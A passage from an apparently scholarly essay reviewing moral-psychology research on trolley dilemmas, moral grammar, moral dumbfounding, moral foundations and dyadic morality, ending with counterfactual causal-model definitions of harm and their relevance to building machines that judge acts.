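The footbridge differs from the switch in two respects. The man uses the person's body as a means of stopping the boxcar, and he kills with the force of his own muscles, which psychologists call personal force. Joshua Greene, Cushman and co-workers separated the two in 2009 by giving different versions of the story to different groups of Americans. Three of the versions show the pattern:

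| What the man does | Does he need the person's body to stop the trolley? | Does he use personal force? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the person off the bridge | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Drops the person through a trapdoor by remote switch | Yes | No | 63% |
| Knocks the person off the bridge while running to a switch that will divert the trolley | No | Yes | 81% |

People objected most when the man used personal force on someone whose body he needed to stop the trolley. Most accepted the collision, so personal force alone isn't enough to make people disapprove. Pushing the person with a pole was about as unpopular as pushing by hand, so touching the victim doesn't explain the disapproval.

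Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated these experiments in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), grouping the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Personal force lowered approval in all three. In the Western cluster, it again mattered more when the man needed the victim's body, but the evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive in the other two, where the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. They found no strong link between a country's individualism and its people's judgments. People in many cultures therefore seem averse to personal force, but intention may not strengthen that aversion everywhere.

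### A grammar of acts and effects

Few people can say why they treat these cases differently. In Hauser's survey, fewer than a third of those who approved of diverting the trolley and disapproved of pushing gave a reason that could explain the difference. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) conclude that people apply some moral principles unconsciously and could not have learned them from explicit teaching.

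Similarly, native speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained this by proposing that speakers have unconscious knowledge of rules, some of it innate. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, makes the same proposal about morality. He thinks people are intuitive lawyers who convert a story into a description of acts and then apply legal rules to it.

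The conversion has five steps:

1. Put the events in order of time.
2. Work out what caused what. "He killed her" becomes "he did something that caused her death".
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
4. Work out what the agent intended. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, assume that he was aiming at the good effect. Whatever had to happen for him to achieve it is a means, and any other effect is a side effect.
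5. Look for acts of a forbidden kind, and note whether each is an end, a means or a side effect.

The two kinds of forbidden act that matter here are killing and battery. In law, battery is harmful or offensive contact with someone who hasn't consented to it.

Mikhail then applies the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine explains why many people would let a pilot bomb a munitions factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but would not let him bomb the same civilians to frighten their government into surrender. In Mikhail's version, an act that would otherwise be forbidden is permissible if it meets four conditions:

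- The battery or killing is neither the agent's end nor his means.
- He aims at the good effects and not at the bad ones.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
- No morally better alternative is available.

The two cases then come out as follows:

| Step | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The man flips the switch, the boxcar turns away from the five, and it hits one person | The man pushes a person, the boxcar hits them and slows, and it doesn't reach the five |
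| Causes | Flipping the switch saves five and kills one | Pushing saves five and kills one |
| Good and bad effects | Five people survive and one dies | Five people survive and one dies |
| Intention | He aims to save the five by turning the boxcar, and the collision is a side effect | He aims to save the five by making the boxcar hit the person |
| Forbidden acts | Battery and killing, both as side effects | Battery as a means, and killing |
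| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

The rules include battery because the man on the bridge could argue that he never intended a death, since his plan would work just as well if the large person survived the collision. But he did intend the collision. Because that unwanted contact is his means, the act fails the first condition whether or not he intended the death.

A programmer could write down the rules in an afternoon, but the conversion would take much longer. Readers assume, without being told, that the large person on the footbridge hasn't agreed to be pushed, and a machine would have to make the same assumption before it could recognise the push as a battery. Mikhail argues that people supply so much of this structure themselves that part of their moral knowledge must be innate, although he claims that the evidence he reviews gives only "modest support" for an innate moral faculty.

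### How well the grammar predicts

Mikhail's rules correctly predict that more people will approve of the switch than of the footbridge, but they do worse on the loop. The boxcar will kill the five unless it hits the person on the loop, so the collision is a means and the rules forbid the act. Yet on average across the countries in Awad and colleagues' study, 72% of participants approved of it. Mikhail's defenders can reply that people find it hard to tell whether a death on the loop is intended or merely foreseen, which would explain why approval of the loop falls between approval of the other two cases.

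Hauser and his co-workers ran a better-controlled test using two versions of the loop case. In one, a heavy man stands on the loop and his body stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy object stops the trolley, and the man stands in front of the object. The man dies in both versions, but his body is the means of saving the five only in the first. About 56% approved in the first version and 72% in the second. This 16-point difference supports the doctrine of double effect, but it is much smaller than the 73-point difference between diverting the trolley and pushing a man in the same survey.

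Greene's trapdoor case is harder for Mikhail's theory to explain. Dropping someone in front of a trolley is battery, just as pushing them is, and in both versions the man needs the victim's body to stop the trolley. Mikhail's rules forbid both acts, but approval doubled when the man opened the trapdoor with a remote switch instead of pushing the victim. Adding personal force to the rules would account for the difference, but it would fit oddly with the idea that people judge like intuitive lawyers, since no court would treat murder as a lesser offence because the killer used a trapdoor.

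The grammar also gives one verdict per case, while people disagree. If half of a sample would push, a rule that forbids pushing is wrong about that half. Mikhail could answer with Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what people know, and performance, which is how they use that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired or distracted speaker, for example, can produce an ungrammatical sentence despite knowing the language. But a theory that attributes half the answers to faulty performance is hard to test.

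### The chairman and the environment

Double effect depends on what the agent intended, and Mikhail's method works only if people can judge the intention before they reach a moral verdict. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found evidence that they don't. He told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

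Eighty-two percent of those who heard that the programme did harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the other group said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman's attitude and foresight were the same in both stories, which differed only in whether the side effect was good or bad. If people decide what was intentional partly by how bad it was, intention can't be a neutral input to a moral rule, because a programmer would need to make a moral judgment before supplying that input.

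This is less damaging to Mikhail than it looks, because his steps already run in that order. People mark effects as good or bad in the third step and work out intentions in the fourth, so they make a badness judgment about the outcome before they reach a norm judgment about the act. The reasoning would be circular only if people had to know that the act was forbidden before they could call its outcome bad, and they don't need to know that to see that a death is bad.

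The direction of the effect is a bigger problem, because Mikhail's default is to treat bad effects as unintended, whereas Knobe's participants called a bad side effect intentional. Most people approve of the man throwing the switch, but if they thought of him as they think of the chairman, they would say that he intentionally killed someone and would presumably forbid it.

One reply is that "intentionally" doesn't mean "as a means or an end". People who say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally are much less likely to say that harming it was his intention. Double effect needs only the narrower idea, which can be tested without mentioning blame by asking whether the plan would still work if the bad effect didn't happen. The chairman would make the same profit if the environment were unharmed, and the man at the switch would still save the five if the side track were empty. But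 the man on the footbridge couldn't save them without someone to push.

Experiments give this reply some support. In 2011, Cushman and Liane Young found that people still saw means as more intentional than side effects in versions of such cases with no moral content. These differences helped explain people's moral judgments of the matching moral cases. Edouard Machery showed that something like Knobe's effect can occur without a moral wrong. When a customer bought a drink even though the price had gone up by a dollar, nearly everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the drink came with a free commemorative cup he didn't care about, far fewer said he got the cup intentionally. Machery proposes that people see a cost as something the agent accepts to get a benefit.

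The structural test therefore keeps the rule usable, but it doesn't help someone who determines intention by asking people. Volunteers who label stories for a machine will tend to mark bad side effects as intentional, so the machine will learn a concept of intention that partly reflects their disapproval.

### Greene's two processes

Greene's dual-process theory explains the trolley judgments by emotional responses rather than a moral grammar. In this theory, the thought of pushing someone to their death triggers an automatic emotional response that leads most people to reject the act. Flipping a switch triggers little emotion, so people count the lives and choose the smaller loss. Greene links the emotional response to deontological judgments, which treat some acts as forbidden even when they would do more good than harm, and the counting to utilitarian judgments, which depend on the total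 of good and harm.

His earliest evidence came from brain scans. In 2001 he and his co-workers found that dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion than dilemmas like the switch did. Participants also seemed to take longer when they approved of an up-close killing, as if they had to overrule a first reaction. In a later experiment, participants judged dilemmas while watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their other judgments, although it didn't make utilitarian judgments less common.

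In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported on six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that is important for social emotions. These patients approved of harms like the push more often than healthy people did, as one would expect if the damage had weakened their emotional reaction against such harms.

Later studies have weakened some of this evidence. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times from 2001 and found that the delay depended on a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the killing. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer immediately under time pressure, then let them think and answer again. Most of those who ended with the utilitarian answer had also given it the first time, which suggests that for them, at least, saving the greater number was also an intuition.

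It is also doubtful that approving of the push shows much concern for the greater good. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave about 200 students a set of sacrificial dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. Students who enjoyed hard thinking were somewhat more likely to endorse sacrifice (a correlation of 0.23), as Greene would predict, but so were students with stronger psychopathic traits (0.24). A student may approve of the push after careful thought or because it causes them no emotional alarm, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Cushman's distinction between the value of an act and the value of its outcome doesn't rely on a contrast between emotion and reason, since both values can involve feeling.

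### Should anyone trust the alarm?

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer think the psychology has consequences for ethics. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, and Singer suggests that an aversion to hands-on violence evolved under those conditions. No such aversion could have evolved to flipping railway switches. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing is ancient or new, so if this evolved aversion makes people recoil from the push, their reaction is no evidence that pushing is wrong. Greene argues more broadly that many deontological theories are attempts to find reasons for reactions of this kind.

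Selim Berker replies in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the science adds no support to the argument's conclusion. Experiments can show that people respond to personal force, but the argument also needs the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant, which experiments can't show. Berker thinks people can support that premise only by consulting their moral intuitions, which the argument was meant to put in doubt. Evolutionary origins don't help to choose between the two sides either, because natural selection presumably also shaped the concern for others that makes people want to save the five.

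Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise but thinks he can choose one that nobody disputes. This seems right, within limits. If a study showed that jurors gave harsher sentences to black defendants, nobody would dismiss it for presupposing that race is irrelevant to guilt. The study would still be informative, because the jurors might not have known what they were responding to. Similarly, hardly anyone who refuses to push would say it was because pushing uses muscles, and many would be embarrassed to learn that this affected their judgment.

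But discounting personal force doesn't get Greene all the way to utilitarianism. In his own figures, personal force can account for the 32-point gap between the push and the trapdoor. The trapdoor and the accidental collision are 18 points apart, and they differ in whether the man needs the victim's body. That gap is close to the 16 points Hauser found between the two loops. Utilitarians and their opponents disagree about whether it matters that someone uses a person as a means, so the premise would be disputed here, and Berker's objection holds.

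### Order effects among philosophers

A debunking argument would avoid Berker's objection if it relied on a factor that everyone agrees is morally irrelevant, such as the order in which a survey presents the cases. People who judge the footbridge push first tend to judge the switch more harshly afterwards. They seem reluctant to approve of killing one person to save five when they have just condemned it.

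In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people saw the cases changed philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities, although many philosophers have taught these cases for years. The cases concerned double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck. The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, so some of them seem to have fitted their principles to what they had just said about the cases.

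Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried again in 2015 with a forced delay, during which they encouraged participants to think about other ways of describing the case. The delay made no difference, and the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

These results count against treating a single answer as a person's settled view. They don't favour either side in the dispute about utilitarianism, because the order changes both approval of the switch and support for double effect. Awad and colleagues showed their three cases in random order, which keeps order effects from distorting a country's average but doesn't show what a particular participant would have said if the footbridge had come last instead of first. Replacing the volunteers with professional ethicists wouldn't keep such framing effects out of a model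 trained on individual answers.

### Five mice and one

Bostyn and his co-workers tested whether people's answers to imaginary dilemmas like these predict what they do. Students answered a set of dilemmas, then came to a laboratory one or two weeks later. Each student saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to a shock machine. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine gave no shocks, but the students learned that only afterwards.

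Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. In a separate group of 83 who only read about the mice, 34% said they wouldn't press it. The earlier answers about sacrificing people predicted what the second group said they would do, but Bostyn and colleagues found no significant link between those answers and what the first group did. However, students in the first group who had endorsed sacrifice in their earlier answers were less uncomfortable about their choice and doubted it less.

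The result does not fit Greene's theory well. Real animals about to suffer should set off a stronger alarm than a written description of them, so more people should refuse to act, yet fewer did. The result fits better with the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people were also more willing to cause harm than answers to an imagined version suggested, although those people did it for money, while these students did it to spare five mice. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may answer imagined dilemmas partly to look good, or may misjudge a situation they have never been in.

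One reason for caution is that the students doubted the shocks were real. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that the shocks were fake, they answered 55% on average. Bostyn and colleagues argue that the setup was still convincing, because most students felt very uncomfortable and the results were similar without the 12 who had been certain that no shock would come. Mice may also be poor substitutes for people. And since conduct reflects more than moral judgment, a gap between people's answers to dilemmas and their conduct doesn't show that the dilemmas fail to measure judgment.

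The experiment may also have missed a link between answers and conduct because the link was weak. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculated that they had a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the group that only read about the mice, but the chance of detecting a weaker link was lower. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment from Bostyn's group, did find a link. Its 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive real electric shocks or to redirect the pain to a third person, and their answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

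The same experiment is also relevant to distance, which is important in Singer's argument. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone when they felt physically closer to them. In the experiment with real shocks, however, physical proximity had no significant effect on what people chose. If that result holds up, the aversion to harming someone close by may affect what people say about a dilemma more than what they do in one.

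Participants in the shock experiment made the choice twice, and watched the volunteers receive the first shocks in between. About a third changed their decision, mostly to share the pain more equally. One said they had deliberately done the opposite of the first time. Mikhail's rules can't represent the aim of sharing pain equally, because the acts, causes and intentions are the same in both rounds, and none of the five steps records who has already been hurt.

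## Offences without victims: whether all wrongs are seen as harms

Someone dies in every trolley case, and Mikhail's rules start from killing and battery. But people also condemn acts that seem to hurt nobody, such as eating a pet dog that has died in an accident. Psychologists disagree about whether these people are responding to something other than harm or see a harm that the researchers don't. If every moral judgment were about harm, a machine could rank acts by estimating only how much harm each one did.

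### Hitting and chewing gum

In the 1970s Elliot Turiel began asking children about broken rules. Children will say it is wrong to hit a classmate and also wrong to chew gum in class. Turiel and his co-workers then asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it. Children as young as three or four tend to say that an act like chewing gum would then be fine, but that hitting would still be wrong. They also think hitting is more serious, and when explaining why, they point to the victim's pain instead of the rule.

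Turiel concluded that people distinguish between moral rules, which protect against harm and injustice, and conventions, which hold only because an authority or custom supports them. A designer could use this distinction to build a machine that lets a school or country change its conventions but not its moral rules.

In 1995 James Blair seemed to find people who lacked the distinction. He put Turiel's questions to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. Blair thought that most people find signs of distress so unpleasant that they learn to treat harmful acts as a special kind of wrong, and that psychopaths don't react this way. He therefore expected the psychopaths to treat hitting like a breach of convention, which permission would excuse. They did not separate the two kinds of act, and they mentioned victims' welfare less often than the other patients did. But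 they said both kinds would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they answered this way to convince the staff they had reformed.

If the psychopaths in Blair's small study condemned everything as a strategy, their answers don't show what they understood. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of the test in which nobody could do well that way, because they told the prisoners how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even without a rule. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. Psychopaths may care less about harm than other people do, but Blair's study is no longer a good reason to think they can't recognise a moral wrong.

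Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and co-workers also challenged Turiel's distinction between moral rules and conventions in 2007. They noted that researchers had mostly asked about playground harms, so they tested others. In one story, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on watch. Many more participants accepted the whipping when the story was set three hundred years ago, and whipping was common practice, than when it was set today. Turiel's defenders can reply that participants may have thought whipping prevented worse harm on dangerous voyages. That is plausible, but if so, questions about custom and permission don't reliably identify moral rules, because the answers also depend on a person's other beliefs.

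People judge some harmless acts to be morally wrong. In 2002 Shaun Nichols found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit into his own glass before drinking from it, even if the host had allowed it.

### Julie and Mark

Haidt and his co-workers tried to write a story in which nobody is harmed. Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once while on holiday together. Both want to, and they use two kinds of contraception. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The researchers asked people whether this was OK.

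In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) told about 30 students at the University of Virginia the story of the siblings who have sex. An interviewer challenged whatever reasons the students gave, and could point to the contraception if they mentioned inbreeding, or to the happy ending if they mentioned emotional damage. According to Stanley (2019), 80% said at first that the siblings' behaviour was not OK, and only 32% thought it was OK by the end, so about two-thirds still condemned it.

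Many of them said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his co-workers called this moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that this flustered some students, while others seemed "comfortably dumbfounded". *The causal cognition of wrong doing* recounts that the researchers also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and invited the students to drink it. The students strongly rejected that too, though presumably few thought drinking it would be immoral.

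Haidt argues that people feel a flash of revulsion, know at once that the act is wrong, and only then look for reasons. If he is right, people often talk about harm to justify a judgment they have already made. However, the evidence that revulsion drives moral judgment is poor. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, cites an analysis of more than 50 studies in which researchers made participants feel disgusted. The effect on their moral judgments was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared after a correction for unpublished results. People might still judge intuitively without feeling disgusted.

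### What the students believed

Haidt's argument works only if the students accepted that the story was harmless. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 other students to rate how believable they found the story's claims, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

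Royzman and his co-workers then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. Fifteen of them chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so Haidt would presumably have counted them as dumbfounded. But all 21 expected bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to give up their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

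Some of these students gave up reasons that the interviewer hadn't refuted. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still acted recklessly. In the same way, people can blame Julie and Mark for risking their relationship even if it wasn't harmed.

In a final study of 53 students, only 14 both accepted that the story was harmless and thought that breaking a norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Four of those 14 had said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK. After interviews about the inconsistency, Royzman and colleagues counted one of the 53 students as dumbfounded.

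This supports the students' rationality more strongly than it supports the idea that all wrongs are harms. In the same study, 42% said that breaking an established norm for fun is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. When asked why, most of those students mentioned bad consequences on a larger scale, so they may have been thinking of the harm that would follow if people generally ignored the norm.

Cillian McHugh and his colleagues think that Royzman explained away too much. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), interviewers challenged people about four stories, and in 17% of the responses people admitted they had no reason. In two later computer versions, the figures were 20% and 16%.

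Another article by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, *Reasons or rationalizations*, objects that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that a person's judgment is based on it. Someone who decides not to swim because it is too much effort can also agree that the beach would have been crowded. In their first study, 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did still endorsed one of Royzman's reasons for condemning it.

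McHugh and his co-workers therefore excluded people only if they had endorsed one of these reasons and had also given it when explaining their judgment in their own words. In their largest study, with 502 participants, this left 294, of whom 52 (18%) were dumbfounded, saying that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. Royzman's criteria would have left 84, with 9 dumbfounded (11%). Under a third set of criteria, an appeal to harm counted only if the participant also objected to boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. These criteria produced the highest figure, 69 out of 345 (20%), but they are hard to defend, since a person can worry about damage to a family and still think that boxers may agree to hit each other.

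Moral dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but much less common than Haidt's first experiment suggested. Most people who condemn the siblings have a reason, or can find one when they need it.

### Learning that something is wrong without learning why

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, explain dumbfounding by the way people learn. People who have repeatedly treated an act as wrong come to do so automatically, even if they have never heard a reason. The researchers compare this to a frequent traveller quickly deciding what to pack because she has done it so often. People pick up reasons when they argue about lying and stealing, but they rarely discuss incest. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, give the example of a Scottish committee that took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting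 adults.

On this account, dumbfounding also happens outside morality, as when people struggle to say why an imaginary creature is or isn't a cat. It also holds that no single feature, such as harm, makes an act seem wrong to people, because what they notice about the act depends on the context and their goals. This favours a learned function over a definition. But the theory can accommodate almost any pattern of judgments, and nobody can check it against a person's complete history of learning. McHugh and his co-workers also concede that it doesn't directly predict why people treat harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect.

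### Five foundations

Haidt came to think that people care about several things besides harm. In 1993 he, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts such as using an old national flag to clean a bathroom. Wealthier Philadelphians mostly did not think such acts were wrong if they hurt nobody, while poorer participants, especially in Brazil, were more likely to condemn them. When Royzman and colleagues gave the flag story to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania, 27% called the act morally wrong and 4% wanted to punish it. Those who condemned it cited respect for the nation and its history.

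Moral foundations theory, which Haidt developed with Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and others, holds that people are born ready to learn at least five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Cultures and political groups then develop them to different degrees.

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has six scored questions for each foundation. Three ask how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to deciding whether an act is right or wrong. The other three ask how far people agree with a statement, such as that chastity is an important virtue. Answers run from 0 to 5, and a person's score for each foundation is the average of the six. In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that American liberals gave more weight to care and fairness than to the other three foundations, while conservatives weighted all five more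 evenly. Researchers now also give the questionnaire to language models.

A designer could treat the foundations as five quantities instead of one, and use a person's scores as weights. Suppose cleaning the bathroom with the flag rates 0 for care and 4 for loyalty. Loyalty would add 0.4 to the act's badness for someone whose loyalty weight is 0.1, and 3.2 for someone whose weight is 0.8. But nobody has settled how many quantities there should be. The five-part structure fitted poorly when researchers tested it across 27 countries, and a revised questionnaire from 2023 splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

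In 2011, Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe provided better evidence that purity differs from harm by comparing accidental and deliberate violations. People largely excused someone who poisoned a friend by accident, but were less ready to excuse someone who unknowingly slept with a sibling. If intent counts for less in judgments of impurity, a formula that weighted belief as heavily as Cushman's participants did would give the wrong results for impure acts.

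In 2015, Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney found that the acts researchers had used to represent impurity in experiments of this kind were stranger and less severe than those they had used to represent harm. Differences in how people responded to the two groups of stories might therefore come from the strangeness or severity of the acts.

### Agents, victims and damage

Gray, who worked with Cushman on the fake-gun experiment, thinks harm alone can unite these concerns. In their theory of dyadic morality, he and Chelsea Schein propose that people compare an act with a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The better the act fits, the more immoral it seems. "Harm" here means harm as an observer perceives it, whether or not the act made anyone worse off. The victim can be a child, a forest, a nation or a soul.

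In one demonstration, people read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who then cried. They assume that he did something immoral, even though the verb is made up. They can't have learned a rule against gishing, so they must be responding to the rest of the sentence. This suggests that an intention and a suffering victim can be enough for condemnation, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

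Schein and Gray also think that seeing an act as harmful makes it seem wrong, and that learning to call an act wrong makes it seem harmful. John Harvey Kellogg condemned masturbation by quoting a claim that it had done more damage to humanity than plague, war or smallpox. Haidt would treat this as a justification that came after the judgment. On the dyadic theory, Kellogg may really have seen masturbation as harmful, and this may have strengthened his disapproval.

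In 2014, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested whether people invent victims only to defend their judgments. They asked people about supposedly victimless acts, such as covering a Bible with faeces. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to see a victim than people who had time to think, although more time should have made it easier to invent one. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook chapter, accordingly combines Turiel's emphasis on harm with Haidt's emphasis on intuition and culture.

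Jake Womick, Gray and co-workers recently applied the theory to politics. In eight studies, they asked Americans how vulnerable they thought various targets were, including the environment, marginalised groups, powerful people such as police officers, and the divine. Liberals tended to see some targets as very vulnerable and others as hardly vulnerable, while conservatives saw people as more alike in their vulnerability. The ratings helped to explain disagreements about issues such as immigration, abortion and climate change. Two people who agree that it is wrong to hurt the vulnerable can therefore still disagree about a protester who throws paint at a police officer. But most of these results are correlations, and people may call a group vulnerable because they already support its cause.

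### Whether perceived harm explains anything

If harm is whatever an observer perceives as harm, and people perceive harm in whatever they condemn, the theory risks being reduced to the claim that people condemn what they condemn. It avoids this if researchers can measure perceived harm separately from wrongness and could find one without the other. McHugh and colleagues compared the two in the Julie and Mark case, using answers from 723 people. They measured perceived harm in two ways, by asking people whether they could believe the harmless ending and by checking whether they had mentioned harm in their own reasons.

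| What the participant thought of the act | Harm measured by direct questions | Harm measured by the participant's own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and harmful | 67% | 21% |
| Neither wrong nor harmful | 16% | 24% |
| Wrong but not harmful | 8% | 54% |
| Harmful but not wrong | 9% | 1% |

The dyadic theory predicts the first two rows, which contain 83% of people on one measure and 45% on the other. McHugh and his co-workers prefer the stricter measure, but it is unfair to the theory, which holds that people perceive harm intuitively and so could do so without mentioning it. The direct questions probably overstate support for the theory, because someone who already condemns the siblings has a motive to doubt that the act was harmless. Even so, 8% called the act wrong after accepting that it would do no harm.

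Schein and Gray reply that people see harm in cases like these first and need effort to conclude that there was none, so a considered answer doesn't show what they first saw. The experiment with quick answers suggests this, and it could have come out the other way, so the theory is testable. But if a quick "yes" counts in the theory's favour and a considered "no" doesn't count against it, very little that people say about Julie and Mark could refute it.

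Harms that people don't consider wrong raise a different problem. A judge who sends a thief to prison intends to make him suffer, but most people don't think she acts immorally. Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow call such cases "wrongless harms". Schein and Gray can answer that, on their theory, condemnation always involves harm, but it also requires a violated norm and a negative feeling, and the judge violates no norm. This answer is reasonable, but it means that a machine couldn't judge wrongness by measuring harm alone, because it would also need the norms.

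A machine would also need a model of the observer. Suppose perceived harm is the product of three ratings between 0 and 1, for intention, damage and the victim's vulnerability. Two people see a protester throw paint at a police officer. Both rate the intention at 1 and the damage at 0.5, but one rates the officer's vulnerability at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. The perceived harm is then 0.1 for the first person and 0.4 for the second, and a machine can't determine which number to use from the act alone.

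The theory might still make it easier to model how a person judges acts. Someone's rating of how vulnerable police officers are should apply to many different acts against them, so a machine could learn a limited set of ratings instead of a separate verdict on every act. Researchers could test this by collecting vulnerability ratings first and using them to predict judgments of unfamiliar acts. The test would be complicated because judging an act wrong can also make it seem more harmful. Someone angry about an act against an officer may rate the officer as more vulnerable than they would have before it happened.

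A machine that learned what people perceive as harmful would also learn their mistakes, such as the belief, once common among white Americans, that interracial marriage damaged children and society. Computer scientists who define harm with causal models try to make it depend on what happened and what would have happened otherwise, rather than on who is judging. Under such a definition, a marriage that left nobody worse off would be harmless, but so would what Julie and Mark did in the story.

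## Defining harm with causal models

Philosophers defined harm this way before computer scientists did. Under the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an event is harmful overall for a person if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen (Hanna, 2015, *Harm*). That world is the one most like ours apart from the event's absence and whatever follows from it.

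Let u(e) be how well off she is after event e, and u(no e) how well off she would have been without it. Then:

harm of e = u(no e) − u(e), if this is more than zero

If a broken leg lowers the well-being of the child on the icy street from 10 to 6, the skid did 4 units of harm. A landslide that broke the same leg would have done the same amount of harm, so the formula measures how bad an event is, not whether anyone acted wrongly.

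### Preemption and golf clubs

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley argued that two kinds of case defeat this account. In the first, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so the formula assigns zero harm to the heart attack that killed him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

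In the second, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the formula counts Batman's decision as a harm. Most people would say he only failed to benefit Robin.

According to de Villiers-Botha, in an article also titled *Harm*, Bradley considers the account the most plausible one available but still thinks these problems are fatal to it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote his conclusion that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble", which philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions. Philosophers could then say that the heart attack killed Batman and that the clubs would have pleased Robin, without asking whether either was a harm. Lawmakers would find it harder to do without the concept, since Beckers and his co-authors counted over 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in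 the European Commission's proposal for its AI Act.

Hanna defends the account against both problems, but de Villiers-Botha argues that his defence fails and that the two problems have the same source. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, a forthcoming article, criticises the account Hanna defends for applying the same criterion to every act, when only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises.

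Much of the dispute is about the baseline, the situation to compare with what happened. Suppose a doctor slows a patient's fatal disease with the second-best drug. The patient is better off than she would have been untreated, but worse off than she was last year or would have been on the best drug. Alastair Norcross concludes that an act can be better or worse for someone only relative to a particular alternative. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary view that an act can simply harm a person. Programmers have to choose a baseline even though this dispute is unresolved, because a program can't calculate harm without one.

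### A causal model of two treatments

A program also needs a way to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A structural causal model provides one, using variables, an equation that calculates each variable's value from its causes, and probabilities for background facts that the model doesn't explain. The program keeps the background facts as they were, changes the act, and solves the equations again.

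Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two hypothetical treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is 80% with either treatment.

Their model has three background facts about each patient, all independent of one another. Half of patients are robust enough to recover unaided, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. The equations are:

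- An untreated patient lives if she is robust.
- A patient on Treatment 1 lives if she is robust or not resistant.
- A patient on Treatment 2 lives if she is not allergic.

Multiplying the probabilities gives six groups of patients:
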